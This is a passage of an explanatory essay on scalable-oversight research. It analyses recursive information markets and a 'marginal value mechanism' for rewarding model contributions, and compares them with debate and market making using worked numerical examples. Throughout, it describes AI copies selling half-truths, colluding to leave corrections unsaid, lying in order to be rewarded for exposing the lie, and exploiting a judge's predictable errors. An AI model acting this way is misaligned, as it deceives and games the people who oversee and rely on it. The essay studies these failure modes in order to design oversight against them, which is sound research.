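Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how this can go wrong with a forecasting example, in which the buyer reports the probability of an event and receives the log score as a payoff. Their example is purely numerical, so suppose the event is that a sleep supplement works. A vendor may know whether a certain lab reports a benefit and whether that lab has a poor record.

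| Lab reports a benefit | Lab has a poor record | How often this happens | Chance that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15/32 | 8% |
| No | Yes | 15/32 | 8% |
| Yes | No | 1/24 | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 1/48 | 20% |

A buyer who knows neither fact forecasts 10%, the weighted average of the four rows. If the buyer learns that the lab reports a benefit, only the last two rows remain. The third row is twice as common as the fourth, so the forecast becomes (2 × 50% + 20%)/3 = 40%. If the buyer also learns of the poor record, the forecast falls to 20%.

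Suppose the lab does report a benefit and does have a poor record, and the vendor knows both facts. Before subtracting the price, the ex-post values are:

Report only: 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

Report and record: 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) = 0.04

The vendor can charge about seven times as much for the report alone, which is a half-truth. The paper gives log 0.4 − log 0.1 and log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 1.39 and 0.69, so the half-truth sells for more by that measure too. Those figures are the buyer's gains if the supplement works. The ex-post values above also account for the possibility that it doesn't, in which case a higher forecast lowers the buyer's score.

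It also leaves the buyer worse off than knowing nothing. The next table shows the expected score of each forecast, calculated from the true chance given both facts, 20%.

| What the buyer knows | Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% | −0.54 |
| Report only | 40% | −0.59 |
| Record only | 8.5% | −0.56 |
| Both facts | 20% | −0.50 |

A vendor can't state a false fact in this framework, because a false claim is treated as a true observation that somebody made the claim. The buyer knows how often labs that report a benefit turn out to be right, and adjusts for it. The vendor misleads the buyer only by leaving out that lab's own record.

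### Why advice from one level is not enough

The obvious remedy is to apply the Bazaar to itself. First-level information helps with the original decision, second-level information helps the agent choose which first-level information to buy, and so on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this version successive inspection. The agent makes each decision using only the information it bought for that decision. The value of a second-level fact is how much it improves the first-level purchase, minus its price.

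Their counterexample is about food. Someone can eat a raw legume, rice or a boiled legume. The boiled legume is best, rice is unhealthy, and the raw legume is toxic. Vendors offer three true facts for free:

- First level: legumes are toxic.
- First level: rice is unhealthy.
- Second level: boiling removes the toxins from legumes.

The agent choosing between the first-level facts learns about boiling, but the person deciding what to eat does not, because the agent can pass on only the two first-level facts. Its best option is to pass on the warning about legumes, so that the person eats rice instead of a raw legume. The person misses the best meal even though the agent made no mistake and the fact about boiling was free.

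The problem would disappear if a vendor offered the fact about boiling at the first level. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore consider successive inspection suitable when all vendors have the same information, as copies of one AI model would. In an open market, someone who knows about boiling may speak up only in response to the warning.

### Keeping what the agent bought

In the Recursive Inspection Protocol, whatever the agent buys at deeper levels stays available for every later decision. Offers arrive from the top down, and purchases happen from the bottom up. With two levels, the protocol works as follows:

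1. The buyer posts the original decision, and vendors make first-level offers.
2. The buyer's agent asks which of those offers are worth buying, and vendors make second-level offers.
3. An agent reads all the offers at both levels and chooses which second-level offers to buy.
4. An agent reads the first-level offers, along with the second-level information already bought, and chooses which first-level offers to buy.
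5. The buyer makes the original decision using everything bought at either level.

In the food example, the agent buys the fact about boiling in step 3 and passes it on, and the person boils the legume. Each agent also considers every later decision its purchase could affect, whereas an agent in successive inspection considers only the next one. The buyer's total payoff is the value of the final choice minus the price of everything bought.

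Under the protocol, a vendor can also earn money by correcting a half-truth. Suppose a vendor asks 0.20 for the lab's report, with prices measured on the same scale as the log score. An agent that reads only the report thinks it is worth 0.31 and buys it. The buyer then forecasts 40% and ends up with −0.59 − 0.20 = −0.79. Now suppose another vendor offers the lab's record at the second level. Once the agent has the record, adding the report would improve the expected score only from −0.56 to −0.50, so the agent declines to pay 0.20 for it. The buyer ends up with −0.56 minus the price of the record. The second vendor can therefore charge up to 0.23, the difference between −0.56 and −0.79.

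If both facts had been first-level offers, an agent could have read them together and bought neither. The buyer would have kept the original forecast, which scores −0.54, and the vendor who exposed the half-truth would have earned nothing. In the recursive protocol, the agent in step 3 also reads the record for free, but has to buy it to pass it on.

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if they forget something they knew at an earlier decision, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains. The protocol deliberately creates this situation. The agent in step 4 no longer has the second-level offers that nobody bought, and the buyer in step 5 never gets the rejected offers at either level.

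The protocol is a short procedure that calls itself. Given a decision, it collects offers from vendors and creates a new decision about which offers to buy. It then runs itself on that new decision and uses the information it gets back to settle the original one. The simplified version in the paper has no stopping rule, so a working program needs one, such as a maximum recursion depth.

Inspection cannot hurt a perfectly rational buyer, so if it were free, such a buyer would never need to stop inspecting. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh include a corrected version of the Bazaar paper's proof. But inspection takes time and computing power, so the recursion has to end somewhere, and nobody can correct a misleading offer at the deepest level.

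### Bidding for attention

An agent that has to read every offer can be overwhelmed by vendors with nothing useful to sell. In a 2024 sketch of a recursive market, vendors have to bid for the agent's attention, much as advertisers do:

1. Each vendor attaches two numbers to an offer: a price for the information and a bid for having the agent read it.
2. The buyer looks at the highest bid. If it is more than the cost of reading an offer, the vendor pays the bid to the buyer.
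3. The buyer creates a new agent to decide whether to purchase the information. This agent can take bids from vendors with information about the offer.
4. If the agent decides to buy, the vendor receives the price.

Suppose reading an offer costs 5 cents, and a vendor bids 10 cents for a chance to sell a fact for $1. The vendor pays the 10 cents whether or not the agent buys, so the bid is worthwhile only if the chance of a sale is above 10%. This discourages spam, and the recursion ends when nobody bids enough to cover the cost of reading.

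Bidding alone doesn't favour the truth. A vendor who expects to sell the lab's report for up to 0.31 can outbid one who expects only 0.04 for the report and record together. The correction would have to come one level down, where a vendor could charge up to 0.23 for the record if the report cost 0.20, and so could afford a substantial bid. The sketch has no theorem showing that this would happen reliably.

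### Comparing rules for buying

The protocol doesn't give the best possible result in hindsight. Someone who buys the information that boiled legumes are best could have boiled the legumes without buying anything. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore compare rules for buying information before anyone knows what the vendors will offer.

A rule is called admissible if no decision uses the information offered to improve it unless that information has been paid for. For example, an agent choosing among the first-level offers can read those offers, but can use second-level information only if it has been paid for. Theorem 3.3 states that, for any fixed number of levels, no admissible rule has a higher expected payoff, net of all prices, than the Recursive Inspection Protocol.

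The proof starts with any admissible rule and replaces its decisions one at a time. First, it replaces the rule's choice in the original decision, such as what to eat, with the best one given the purchased information. It then replaces the first-level purchases with the best ones, taking into account how the buyer will now use them. It continues down to the deepest level, where the rule has become the Recursive Inspection Protocol. The expected payoff never falls at any step, so the protocol is at least as good as the starting rule.

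This argument leaves out what the buyer can infer from the agent's choice of what to buy. Suppose vendors offer the mechanic's report for $100 and a free leaflet that has nothing to do with the car. Under the protocol, the agent buys the report if it shows the car is sound, so the buyer gains $900 half the time, or $450 on average. But the buyer and the agent could agree beforehand that the agent will take the leaflet if the car is sound and nothing if it is a lemon. The buyer would then gain $1,000 half the time, or $500 on average, and the mechanic would earn nothing.

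The leaflet trick meets the paper's definition of an admissible rule, so the theorem is false as stated. It would need at least one more condition to exclude such codes. The proof doesn't account for the trick because it improves one decision at a time, and the code is useful only if the agent and the buyer both adopt it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes, for a forgetful player, between a plan that is the best available from the outset and one that can't be improved by changing any single decision while the rest stay the same.

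### Vendors who exploit the recursion

Even with that repair, the theorem would compare ways of buying only for a given set of offers. It would not establish whether vendors will make honest offers.

Suppose a single vendor knows both the lab's report and its record. The vendor offers the report for 0.30 and, at the second level, the record for 0.32. The agent in step 3 can see that the report is misleading. But if it doesn't buy the record, the agent in step 4 will pay 0.30 for the report and the buyer will make a worse forecast. Buying the record leaves the buyer better off than that, so the agent buys it, and the vendor earns more by warning the buyer about the report than by selling it. The buyer gets −0.56 − 0.32 = −0.88, compared with −0.54 for ignoring the market.

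Hubinger's market making has a similar problem: an adversary that plans ahead can lie to collect a reward for exposing the lie. In the protocol, competition would help because another vendor could sell the lab's record for less. A buyer who expected the trick could also become suspicious of the report. But the proof only requires the buyer to have some expectations about what vendors will offer, and does not cover how vendors would respond to a buyer who uses the protocol.

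### Buyers who make mistakes

The theorem assumes that the buyer starts from the same probabilities as the vendors and updates them perfectly. In the supplement example, the buyer knows exactly how much a poor record should lower the forecast. A buyer who wrongly thought the record hardly mattered would not pay for it, and the vendor of the correction would gain nothing by offering it.

Language models don't update their beliefs perfectly either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models a set of hypotheses, starting probabilities and experimental results, then compared their conclusions with the correct calculation. When the models answered without reasoning first, they strayed far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. The probability they gave to the true hypothesis was more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner choosing its own experiments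 would have reached. Reasoning improved every model substantially in one of the two test environments, a version of twenty questions. An agent that inspects offers should therefore probably reason before it buys, which makes each inspection more expensive.

The order of offers, which swayed the Bazaar's buyer agents, can affect newer AI shoppers too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper chose between products in 14,976 trials and picked the first one listed 56.3% of the time. That share rose to about 65% when little else distinguished the options. When the shopper could see pictures, it picked by position almost every time. The researchers could cancel out this bias in their averages by varying the order, but a buyer making a single purchase can't.

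Recursion can still help despite these weaknesses, because a deeper level can supply a fact that an agent overlooked. Finding the best depth for real models will take experiments.

### A server for recursive markets

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also built a working market, called infonomy-server, where people and AI models can buy and sell information. Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes how it works. A buyer posts a question, and the server sends it to vendors whose filters match it. A human vendor can reply at any time. An automated vendor runs on the server and either returns fixed text or uses a language model to write a reply.

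Each reply has a public part and a private part. The buyer can't read the private part, but can start a language model to inspect it and decide whether to buy it. That model can post its own question about the reply and start another model to inspect the answers. The buyer receives the private text of whatever the models buy.

The server shows these deeper questions only to automated vendors, the vendor who wrote the original reply and buyers who have already paid for that reply. This is presumably because a question about a reply may reveal its private text. A person who knows about a lab's poor record would therefore need to have bought the lab's report or set up an automated vendor in advance. The restriction protects private information but reduces the number of people who could correct it.

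The documentation, which may predate the latest version of the server, lists much unfinished work. Budgets, account balances and a web interface were in place, but real payments and software tests were not. The server inspected every reply to a question, and the developer hoped to add a way to choose among them, ideally something like advertising. Another planned change would hide information about a reply the buyer had declined, even if the buyer had paid for it. This would depart from the theorem's protocol, where a buyer who purchases the lab's record but rejects its report still has the record when making the forecast.

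Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest four uses for such a server:

- On a question-and-answer site, people could earn money for useful answers.
- Private laboratories or customers could sell product checks to someone deciding whether to buy a product. The inspectors would then answer to the customer.
- Readers could buy fact-checks and missing context for a web page or social media post, as a paid counterpart to Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to posts.
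- Forecasters in a prediction market could buy facts and arguments relevant to the question they were betting on.

Product checks are probably the easiest of these to evaluate, because buyers eventually find out whether a product works. For a disputed news story, the agent's judgement may be the only measure of whether a fact-check was worth buying.

The paper reports no experiment with the server, so nobody yet knows whether real vendors would offer corrections or whether agents would recognise the good ones. A simple test would give some vendors half-truths and others the missing facts, then compare the decisions the buyer makes with no inspection, one level of inspection and several levels.

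The same market is also difficult to use for training a model. The protocol suits vendors who already have the information and can retrieve it easily, whereas a model in training has to use resources to generate each answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose a separate mechanism for training, which replaces the sale with a reward.

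## The marginal value mechanism: a market-style reward for training

The 2024 sketch of a recursive market also proposed using the market to train models. Human raters would solve problems with help from AI agents. The model in training would act as a vendor, seeing a rater's goal and offering an answer at a price, and its profit would be its reward. Pallavi Sudhir's website lists reinforcement learning from recursive information market feedback as a current project.

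The Recursive Inspection Protocol is a poor fit for training because the model would have to generate offers at every level, many of which nobody would buy. But training has an advantage over an open market: a developer can run as many copies of the model as it likes, all with the same information. If one copy leaves out a lab's poor record, another has the information to point this out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use this in the marginal value mechanism, in which copies of a model take turns speaking and each is rewarded for the change it made to the judge's decision.

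### How the reward works

1. The judge has a decision to make and notes which option they would choose without help.
2. The first copy of the model makes a contribution, and the judge notes which option they would choose now.
3. Further copies take turns. Each one reads everything said so far and adds something, and the judge notes their choice again.
4. The exchange ends when a copy expects that anything it could add would earn less than saying nothing.
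5. The judge, who has now heard everything, estimates how much each change of choice improved the decision. Each copy receives the estimate for its own contribution, minus what the contribution cost.

Write a(n) for the option the judge prefers after n contributions, U for how well an option turns out, and p(n) for the cost of contribution n. The reward for contribution n is then:

R(n) = E[U(a(n)) − U(a(n−1)) | everything said by the end] − p(n)

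Under the marginal value mechanism, what later copies say can raise or lower the reward for an earlier contribution. In ordinary RLHF, the judge reads only the answer being rated.

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) describes a similar mechanism, in which people report what they know about a future event and each is paid the amount by which their information improved the forecast's score. It can't pay anyone until the event's outcome is known, so it can't rate a research plan. The marginal value mechanism uses the judge's final estimate in place of the outcome, and allows any decision in place of the forecast.

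Conitzer also shows why people should report their information and not just a probability. Suppose two people each see a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each alone thinks the chance is 50%, so a market price could stay at 50% even though their combined information settles the question. If they both say what they saw, the forecast goes to 0% or 100%.

The first person to speak earns nothing, while the second earns log 2, or 0.69. Conitzer suggests evening this out by averaging each person's payment over every possible speaking order, which would give them 0.35 each. Copies of one model don't need this averaging, since the first copy has seen both coins and can report both.

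### What a half-truth earns

In the sleep supplement example, the judge forecasts a 10% chance that the supplement works. The forecast rises to 40% after a lab's report of a benefit and falls to 20% after the news that the lab has a poor record. If one copy tells the judge about the report and the next tells them about the record, the judge values both contributions using the final 20%:

Report: 0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) = −0.05

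Record: 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) = 0.09

These rewards are in nats, the unit for log scores that use natural logarithms. The table compares them with the other possibilities, assuming that telling either fact costs nothing.

| What the copies say | Judge's forecast | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 10%, then 40% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Report, then record | 10%, 40%, then 20% | −0.05 | 0.09 |
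| Record, then report | 10%, 8.5%, then 20% | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Both at once | 10%, then 20% | 0.04 | 0 |

The half-truth earns 0.31 only if nobody corrects it, and the next copy can earn 0.09 by correcting it. The first copy therefore does best by stating both facts.

The rewards in each of the last three rows add up to 0.04. Each reward measures the change from the judge's previous choice, so the total depends only on the judge's first and last choices. A model that spoke several times in a row could not earn more by splitting up its information.

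This improves on *How to buy a truth from a liar* and on market making, which both reward an informant for alternating between facts for yes and facts for no. In the earlier example, the adversary got a reward of 1.5 by moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 and back three times. If the judge's opinion moved the same way, the marginal value mechanism would give a reward of −0.14 for each step up and 0.14 for each step back, so the total would be zero.

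The new reward also removes a vendor's incentive to offer a half-truth and then sell the correction, which sold for 0.32 in the recursive market. The two steps now earn 0.04 in total, the same as telling both facts at the start.

### Market making as the yes-or-no case

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the mechanism as a generalisation of market making to tasks other than yes-or-no forecasts. If the judge's decision is what probability to report, and the log score measures how well that decision turns out, the reward before costs follows the same formula as in the self-resolving prediction market, with the judge's final opinion in place of the last trader's report. In market making, the reward is the difference between two successive scores of the predictor.

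In the earlier exchange about a retracted trial, the prediction went from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, and the rules of *AI safety via market making* rewarded the adversary for both changes. If the judge's opinion changed in the same way, the marginal value mechanism would give a reward of −0.50 for mentioning the trial and 0.58 for mentioning the retraction.

Market making produces a model that predicts the judge's opinion, whereas the marginal value mechanism trains the model that supplies the information, which gives the user facts to base a decision on.

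### Who speaks and who stays silent

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must meet this condition from every position the game could reach, including those that never come up in practice. This excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

One way to find such an equilibrium is to work backwards. If the first copy mentions only the lab's report, the second copy earns 0.09 by adding the record and nothing by staying silent, so it adds the record. The first copy should therefore expect −0.05 for mentioning the report alone and 0.04 for mentioning both facts, so it mentions both, and the second copy has nothing left to add.

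Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the general case with the idea of inextensible information. An addition extends what came before if its value to the judge, at the time the judge hears it, is at least zero after costs. A contribution x is inextensible, written [x], if every addition y that extends it allows a further addition z that leaves nothing to gain:

[x] if ∀y ∃z [x, y, z]

Here y and z stand only for additions to what came before. The pattern comes from debate, where a good opening argument has an answer to every objection.

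In the subgame-perfect equilibrium described by Theorem 4.4, the first copy makes the inextensible contribution that the judge values most on hearing it, and every other copy stays silent. In the supplement example, the first copy tells the judge both facts. The other copies affect the outcome only through what they would say if the first copy gave them an opening. A developer could therefore use the trained model without them, much as a model trained by debate can answer without an opponent.

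### Two gaps in the proof

The definition of "extends" requires a value of at least zero. Saying nothing has a value of exactly zero, so it extends everything. What has been said can therefore always be extended, and the definition of "inextensible" loops forever. Requiring a value above zero fixes this.

The proof also assumes that the second copy will lose by saying something a third copy can extend. But the third copy can add to what the second said without refuting it. Suppose a traveller needs a visa, a vaccination and a plug adapter, and each copy may mention only one. The first copy mentions the visa. Whichever item the second copy mentions, the third can mention the last one, leaving nothing to add. The visa alone therefore counts as inextensible, and according to the theorem the second copy should stay silent. Yet the second copy would earn a reward for mentioning the vaccination,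 and the third copy's mention of the adapter would not reduce that reward.

The problem disappears if a copy can mention several things at once, as the paper's framework allows. The second copy can then mention both remaining items, leaving nothing to add, so the visa alone is not inextensible.

The same argument works in general. Suppose the second copy makes an addition, the third copy extends it, nobody can gain by saying more, and the second copy still ends with a net gain. A single copy could then have made both additions and collected both rewards, and nobody could have profitably extended the result, so the first contribution was extensible. If a contribution is inextensible, then, any addition that looks profitable will end in a net loss once another copy replies.

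With these changes and a limited number of facts, the theorem holds except when speaking and staying silent earn the same reward. It still assumes that the judge updates their beliefs perfectly and that every copy foresees every reply.

### Collusion among the copies

Copies under the marginal value mechanism can gain as a pair by making a deal, unlike debaters, whose game is zero-sum. The copies' combined reward is the value of the whole exchange as it appears to a judge who has heard only what they chose to say. In the supplement example, they earn a total of 0.31 if they mention only the report, and 0.04 if either one mentions the record.

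If a developer always used two copies, the copies could stop after the half-truth and do well on average. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore want no fixed limit on the number of speakers. A third copy could join and earn 0.09 by telling the judge about the record, which would turn the first copy's reward negative.

Even without collusion, a fixed limit would let the last speaker tell a half-truth that nobody could then correct. In one of the debate training experiments, the critic learned to attack at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply.

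Allowing more speakers may not be enough, though, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If the model has learned to stay silent after a half-truth, the third copy will probably stay silent too. Training can break this habit if it rewards each copy only for its own contribution, since a copy that happens to mention the record will earn 0.09. Giving every copy the combined total would instead reinforce the silence.

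The theorem does not settle whether players will collude. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but collusion involves several players changing together.

### The judge's extrapolated volition

The mechanism is meant to reward what the judge would approve of if they knew what the model knows. This is a version of extrapolated volition, an idea from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

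*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes RLHF as training a model on the supervisor's immediate, superficial volition. If Fred wants a diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A, a model that knows where the diamond is could still get a good rating by handing him box A, as long as he rates the model before opening the box.

To make the target precise, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh write K for everything the model knows. Ideally, the model would make the contribution x with the highest value of:

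E[U(choice after x) − U(choice before x) | K] − p(x)

The judge's choice after x depends only on x, but the formula calculates that choice's value using all of K. K would be far too large for the model to give the judge, so the paper treats K's cost as infinite.

Yudkowsky meant something much broader, namely what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", among other changes. For example, if Fred wants to kill someone out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The formula above changes only what the judge knows and leaves U, which represents what the judge values, unchanged.

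Staying close to the judge's present values avoids some of the risks that Yudkowsky discusses. A person extrapolated far enough may want things that the present person finds incomprehensible. He thought we should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Under the marginal value mechanism, the judge hears the facts before choosing, so nobody acts on a wish that the judge has not endorsed. But a fact can influence the judge only if some copy finds it worth telling.

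### When the truth costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which the mechanism misses its target. Their version is purely numerical, so suppose a patient must choose between surgery and a drug. The better treatment is worth 1 to the patient and the other is worth 0. Surgery looks better at first, but the model knows enough to tell that the drug is better. Three facts are relevant:

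- A trial found that the drug works better. This costs almost nothing to tell.
- A statistician found an apparent error in the trial. This also costs almost nothing.
- A full reanalysis shows that the statistician was wrong and the trial was right. Producing it costs 100, in the same units as the value of the treatments.

If the first copy mentions the trial, the patient switches to the drug. The second copy can then earn 1 by mentioning the apparent error, which makes the patient switch back and changes the first copy's reward from 1 to −1. A third copy could answer with the reanalysis, but its reward would be 1 − 100 = −99. Nobody will defend the trial, so the first copy does best by saying nothing. The patient has the surgery, even though hearing about the trial alone would have led them to the right choice.

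The second copy would stay silent if it expected someone to produce the reanalysis, because the reanalysis would bring its reward to −1. But the threat of a reanalysis is empty, since no copy would give up 100 to gain 1.

If the reanalysis instead costs less than 1, a third copy would gain by producing it, so the second copy would not point out the apparent error. The first copy could then mention the trial and earn almost 1 without anyone producing the reanalysis. A true claim can therefore go undefended, as long as a copy would gain by defending it if it were challenged.

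A half-truth can also survive because correcting it takes too much effort. If looking up the lab's record reduced a copy's reward by 0.10, the copy that mentioned it would have a net loss of about 0.01, so no copy would mention it. The first copy would earn 0.31 for the report alone, and the judge would end up with a worse forecast than if they had heard nothing. Obfuscated arguments cause a similar problem in debate, because an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw with the resources available.

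Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much the judge can lose in this way. Let V(x) be the value of contribution x given everything the model knows, as in the formula for the target, and let x* be what the first copy says in equilibrium. The bound would have the form:

V(x*) ≥ max V(x) − ε

The maximum is over everything the first copy could say, and ε would be some measure of the cost of defending the right information. The bound has not been proved, and how to measure the cost is undecided. In the treatment example, the patient loses about 1 while the defence costs 100, so a bound with ε equal to 100 would be true but nearly useless. A tighter bound would also let researchers compare oversight methods by the size of their ε, with smaller being better.

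### A test that needs no training

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments with the mechanism, so it is unclear whether a real model would learn to be honest from these rewards. The agent score difference, a measure from the 2025 benchmark, could serve as an easy first test. Researchers tell a model to argue for the right answer, then for a wrong one, and subtract the second reward from the first. A positive score means that the model gets a higher reward for arguing for the right answer.

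The same calculation works for the supplement example, with the full story as the honest answer and the report alone as the misleading one. If the judge rates each answer right after reading it, the difference is 0.04 − 0.31 = −0.27, so the misleading answer gets a higher reward. Under the marginal value mechanism, with another copy ready to correct the half-truth, the difference is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09.

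Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the test on 100 school mathematics problems with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. They used a different scoring rule, under which the highest possible difference is 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge's own opinion, without hearing an argument | 1.24 |
| One unopposed argument, standing in for RLHF | 1.23 |
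| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The model had no more incentive to be truthful when the judge heard one argument than when the judge relied on their own opinion, and the incentive was much worse when the judge could question a consultant. The experiment was small and did not include market making or the marginal value mechanism.

To run the same test on the marginal value mechanism, researchers would need questions where a true but incomplete answer misleads the judge, since school mathematics problems contain few half-truths. They would also need several copies of the model that are free to reply. Even a good result would cover only the kinds of misleading answer they had asked for, and a model in training might discover others.

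## What debate and the markets each require of the judge

Debate, market making and the marginal value mechanism all base rewards on a judge's opinion, but they can give very different rewards for the same arguments, as the following invented example shows.

An AI system has written a change to an online shop's software, and a reviewer must accept or reject it. Accepting a sound change is worth 10. Accepting a flawed one is worth −50, because customers would be unable to pay until someone fixed it. Rejecting the change is worth 0. If the reviewer believes with probability p that the change is sound, accepting it is worth:

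10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

The reviewer should therefore accept only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

A critic objects that the new code will crash if a customer's basket is empty. The writer replies that an earlier line stops empty baskets from reaching the new code.

| What the reviewer has heard | Belief that the change is sound | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the change | 0.90 | 4 | Accept |
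| The objection | 0.40 | −26 | Reject |
| The reply | 0.95 | 7 | Accept |

Suppose that the change really is sound and that arguments cost nothing to make.

### Who earns what

In debate, the writer's reward can be the reviewer's final belief, and the critic's reward one minus that belief. If that belief is 0.95, the writer earns 0.95 and the critic earns 0.05.

In market making, a single adversary would make both points. If the predictor at first matches the reviewer's belief at each stage, the adversary earns 0.50 for the objection and 0.55 for the reply. The predictor's three predictions score −0.22, −0.90 and −0.20. The predictor would score better by predicting 0.95 throughout, and once it learns to do this, neither argument earns the adversary anything.

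Under the marginal value mechanism, the reviewer uses their final belief to value each switch between accepting and rejecting the change. Under that belief, accepting is worth 7 and rejecting is worth 0. The objection led the reviewer to reject the change, so it earns 0 − 7 = −7. The reply led them to accept it again, so it earns +7. If the developer also counts the change itself as a contribution, the change earns 7, because without it the reviewer would have had nothing to accept.

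If the reviewer cannot follow the reply and stays at 0.40, all three methods reward the wrong side. In debate, the critic wins by 0.60 to 0.40. In market making, the adversary earns 0.50 for the objection and nothing for the reply, and the predictor learns to predict 0.40 from the start. Under the marginal value mechanism, accepting the change still seems to be worth −26, so the objection earns +26, the reply earns nothing and the change earns −26.

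Gho and colleagues present market making as an alternative to "a contest of persuasion", but here market making depends on the reviewer's ability just as debate does.

### How reliable the reviewer must be

A critic who knows that the change is sound can stay silent or raise the false objection. In debate, silence leaves the reviewer's probability that the change is sound at 0.90, and the critic scores 0.10. Objecting scores 0.05 if the reviewer understands the reply and 0.60 if not. If q is the chance that the reviewer understands the reply, objecting has the higher expected score unless q is above 91%.

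Under the marginal value mechanism, silence earns 0 and the objection earns, on average:

−7q + 26(1 − q) = 26 − 33q

This is positive unless q is above 79%.

An adversary in market making looks only one step ahead, so it will object whenever objecting moves the prediction. A trained predictor would forecast the reviewer's average final belief, which is 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q). Someone relying on that forecast would accept the change only if the forecast was above 5/6, which again requires q to be above 79%.

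With these numbers, a reviewer who followed 75% of replies would be too unreliable for all three methods. If accepting a flawed change were worth −80, the threshold for both market methods would rise from 79% to 89%. The threshold for debate would stay at 91%, because its rewards don't depend on how bad a mistake is.

### Missing facts, missing skill and fixed errors

The next table shows how the rewards depend on what the reviewer lacks. The last row gives the ability that each method relies on.

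| Reviewer | Debate | Market making | Marginal value mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the earlier line but can check it | Writer 0.95, critic 0.05 | Predictor learns 0.95 | Objection −7, reply +7 |
| Cannot follow the reply | Writer 0.40, critic 0.60 | Predictor learns 0.40 | Objection +26, reply 0 |
| Cannot follow the reply but can run a simple test | Writer 0.95 if a turn is left for the test | Predictor learns 0.95 if a round is left for the test | Objection −7, reply 0, test +7 |
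| Distrusts every change to the payment code | Writer 0.40, critic 0.60 | Predictor learns 0.40 | Objection +26, any reply 0 |
| Must be able to | Tell which side of a dispute is right | Reach the right conclusion from all the arguments | Estimate what each option is worth after hearing everything |

A reviewer who only lacks a fact is the easiest to help, because the reply can supply it. The reviewer must still be able to confirm that the earlier line exists and does what the writer claims, or the critic could invent evidence too. In the hidden-story experiment, judges could trust the quotations because software had checked them against the text.

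A reviewer who lacks time or skill needs a simpler argument. Suppose someone follows the reply with a short test that sends an empty basket through the shop, and running it brings the reviewer's probability to 0.95. The marginal value mechanism pays 7 for the test and nothing for the original reply, which was correct but did not change the reviewer's choice. New speakers can keep trying until one of them persuades the reviewer, whereas a debate may run out of turns.

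Debate also needs a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both before relying on debate. The judge's initial tendency to accept or reject solutions matters too. One of their judges, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject solutions when it saw no arguments, and the largest part of its improvement came from accepting more of the correct ones.

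Predictable errors are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the reviewer distrusts any change to the payment code, and once a critic mentions the payment code, nothing can raise the reviewer's belief above 0.40. The critic can then use this objection equally well against sound and flawed changes. The writer cannot earn more by writing better payment code, only by leaving it alone.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will learn to exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents this. An opponent helped prevent it in their experiment, but in this example the opponent benefits from the flaw. Adding speakers does not help either, because a reply earns nothing if it leaves the reviewer's choice unchanged.

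In a comment on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggested that the adversary could warn the judge against a bad argument by citing the predictor's forecast that the judge should not find it convincing. This would help if the judge would recognise the mistake on reflection, but if the judge would still defend it, the predictor would learn to make forecasts that support it.

### Correct or useful

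Suppose the reply raises the reviewer's belief only to 0.80. Debate rates whether the change is sound, so the writer is the clear winner, by 0.80 to 0.20. But accepting the change is worth −2, so the reviewer should still reject it. The marginal value mechanism rates whether each contribution improved the decision, so it pays 2 for the objection and nothing for the reply.

When a reviewer can only accept or reject an output, useful arguments can go unpaid. If three replies raised the reviewer's belief from 0.40 to 0.60, then 0.80, then 0.95, and only the last changed the decision, only the last would earn anything. A developer could avoid this by asking the reviewer to report a probability instead, since every change of belief would then change the reviewer's answer.

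A debate about correctness can also turn into one about usefulness. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* argues that a judge who cares about consequences will favour whichever answer does the most good, even if it does not address the question. A debater might then win by offering the reviewer valuable but unrelated advice. The marginal value mechanism is less vulnerable to this because the developer fixes the options beforehand, so advice that doesn't bear on whether to accept the change earns nothing.

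The methods also differ in how the exchange works:

| | Debate | Market making | Marginal value mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge gives | A verdict on who is right | A final opinion on the question | An estimate of how much each contribution improved a decision |
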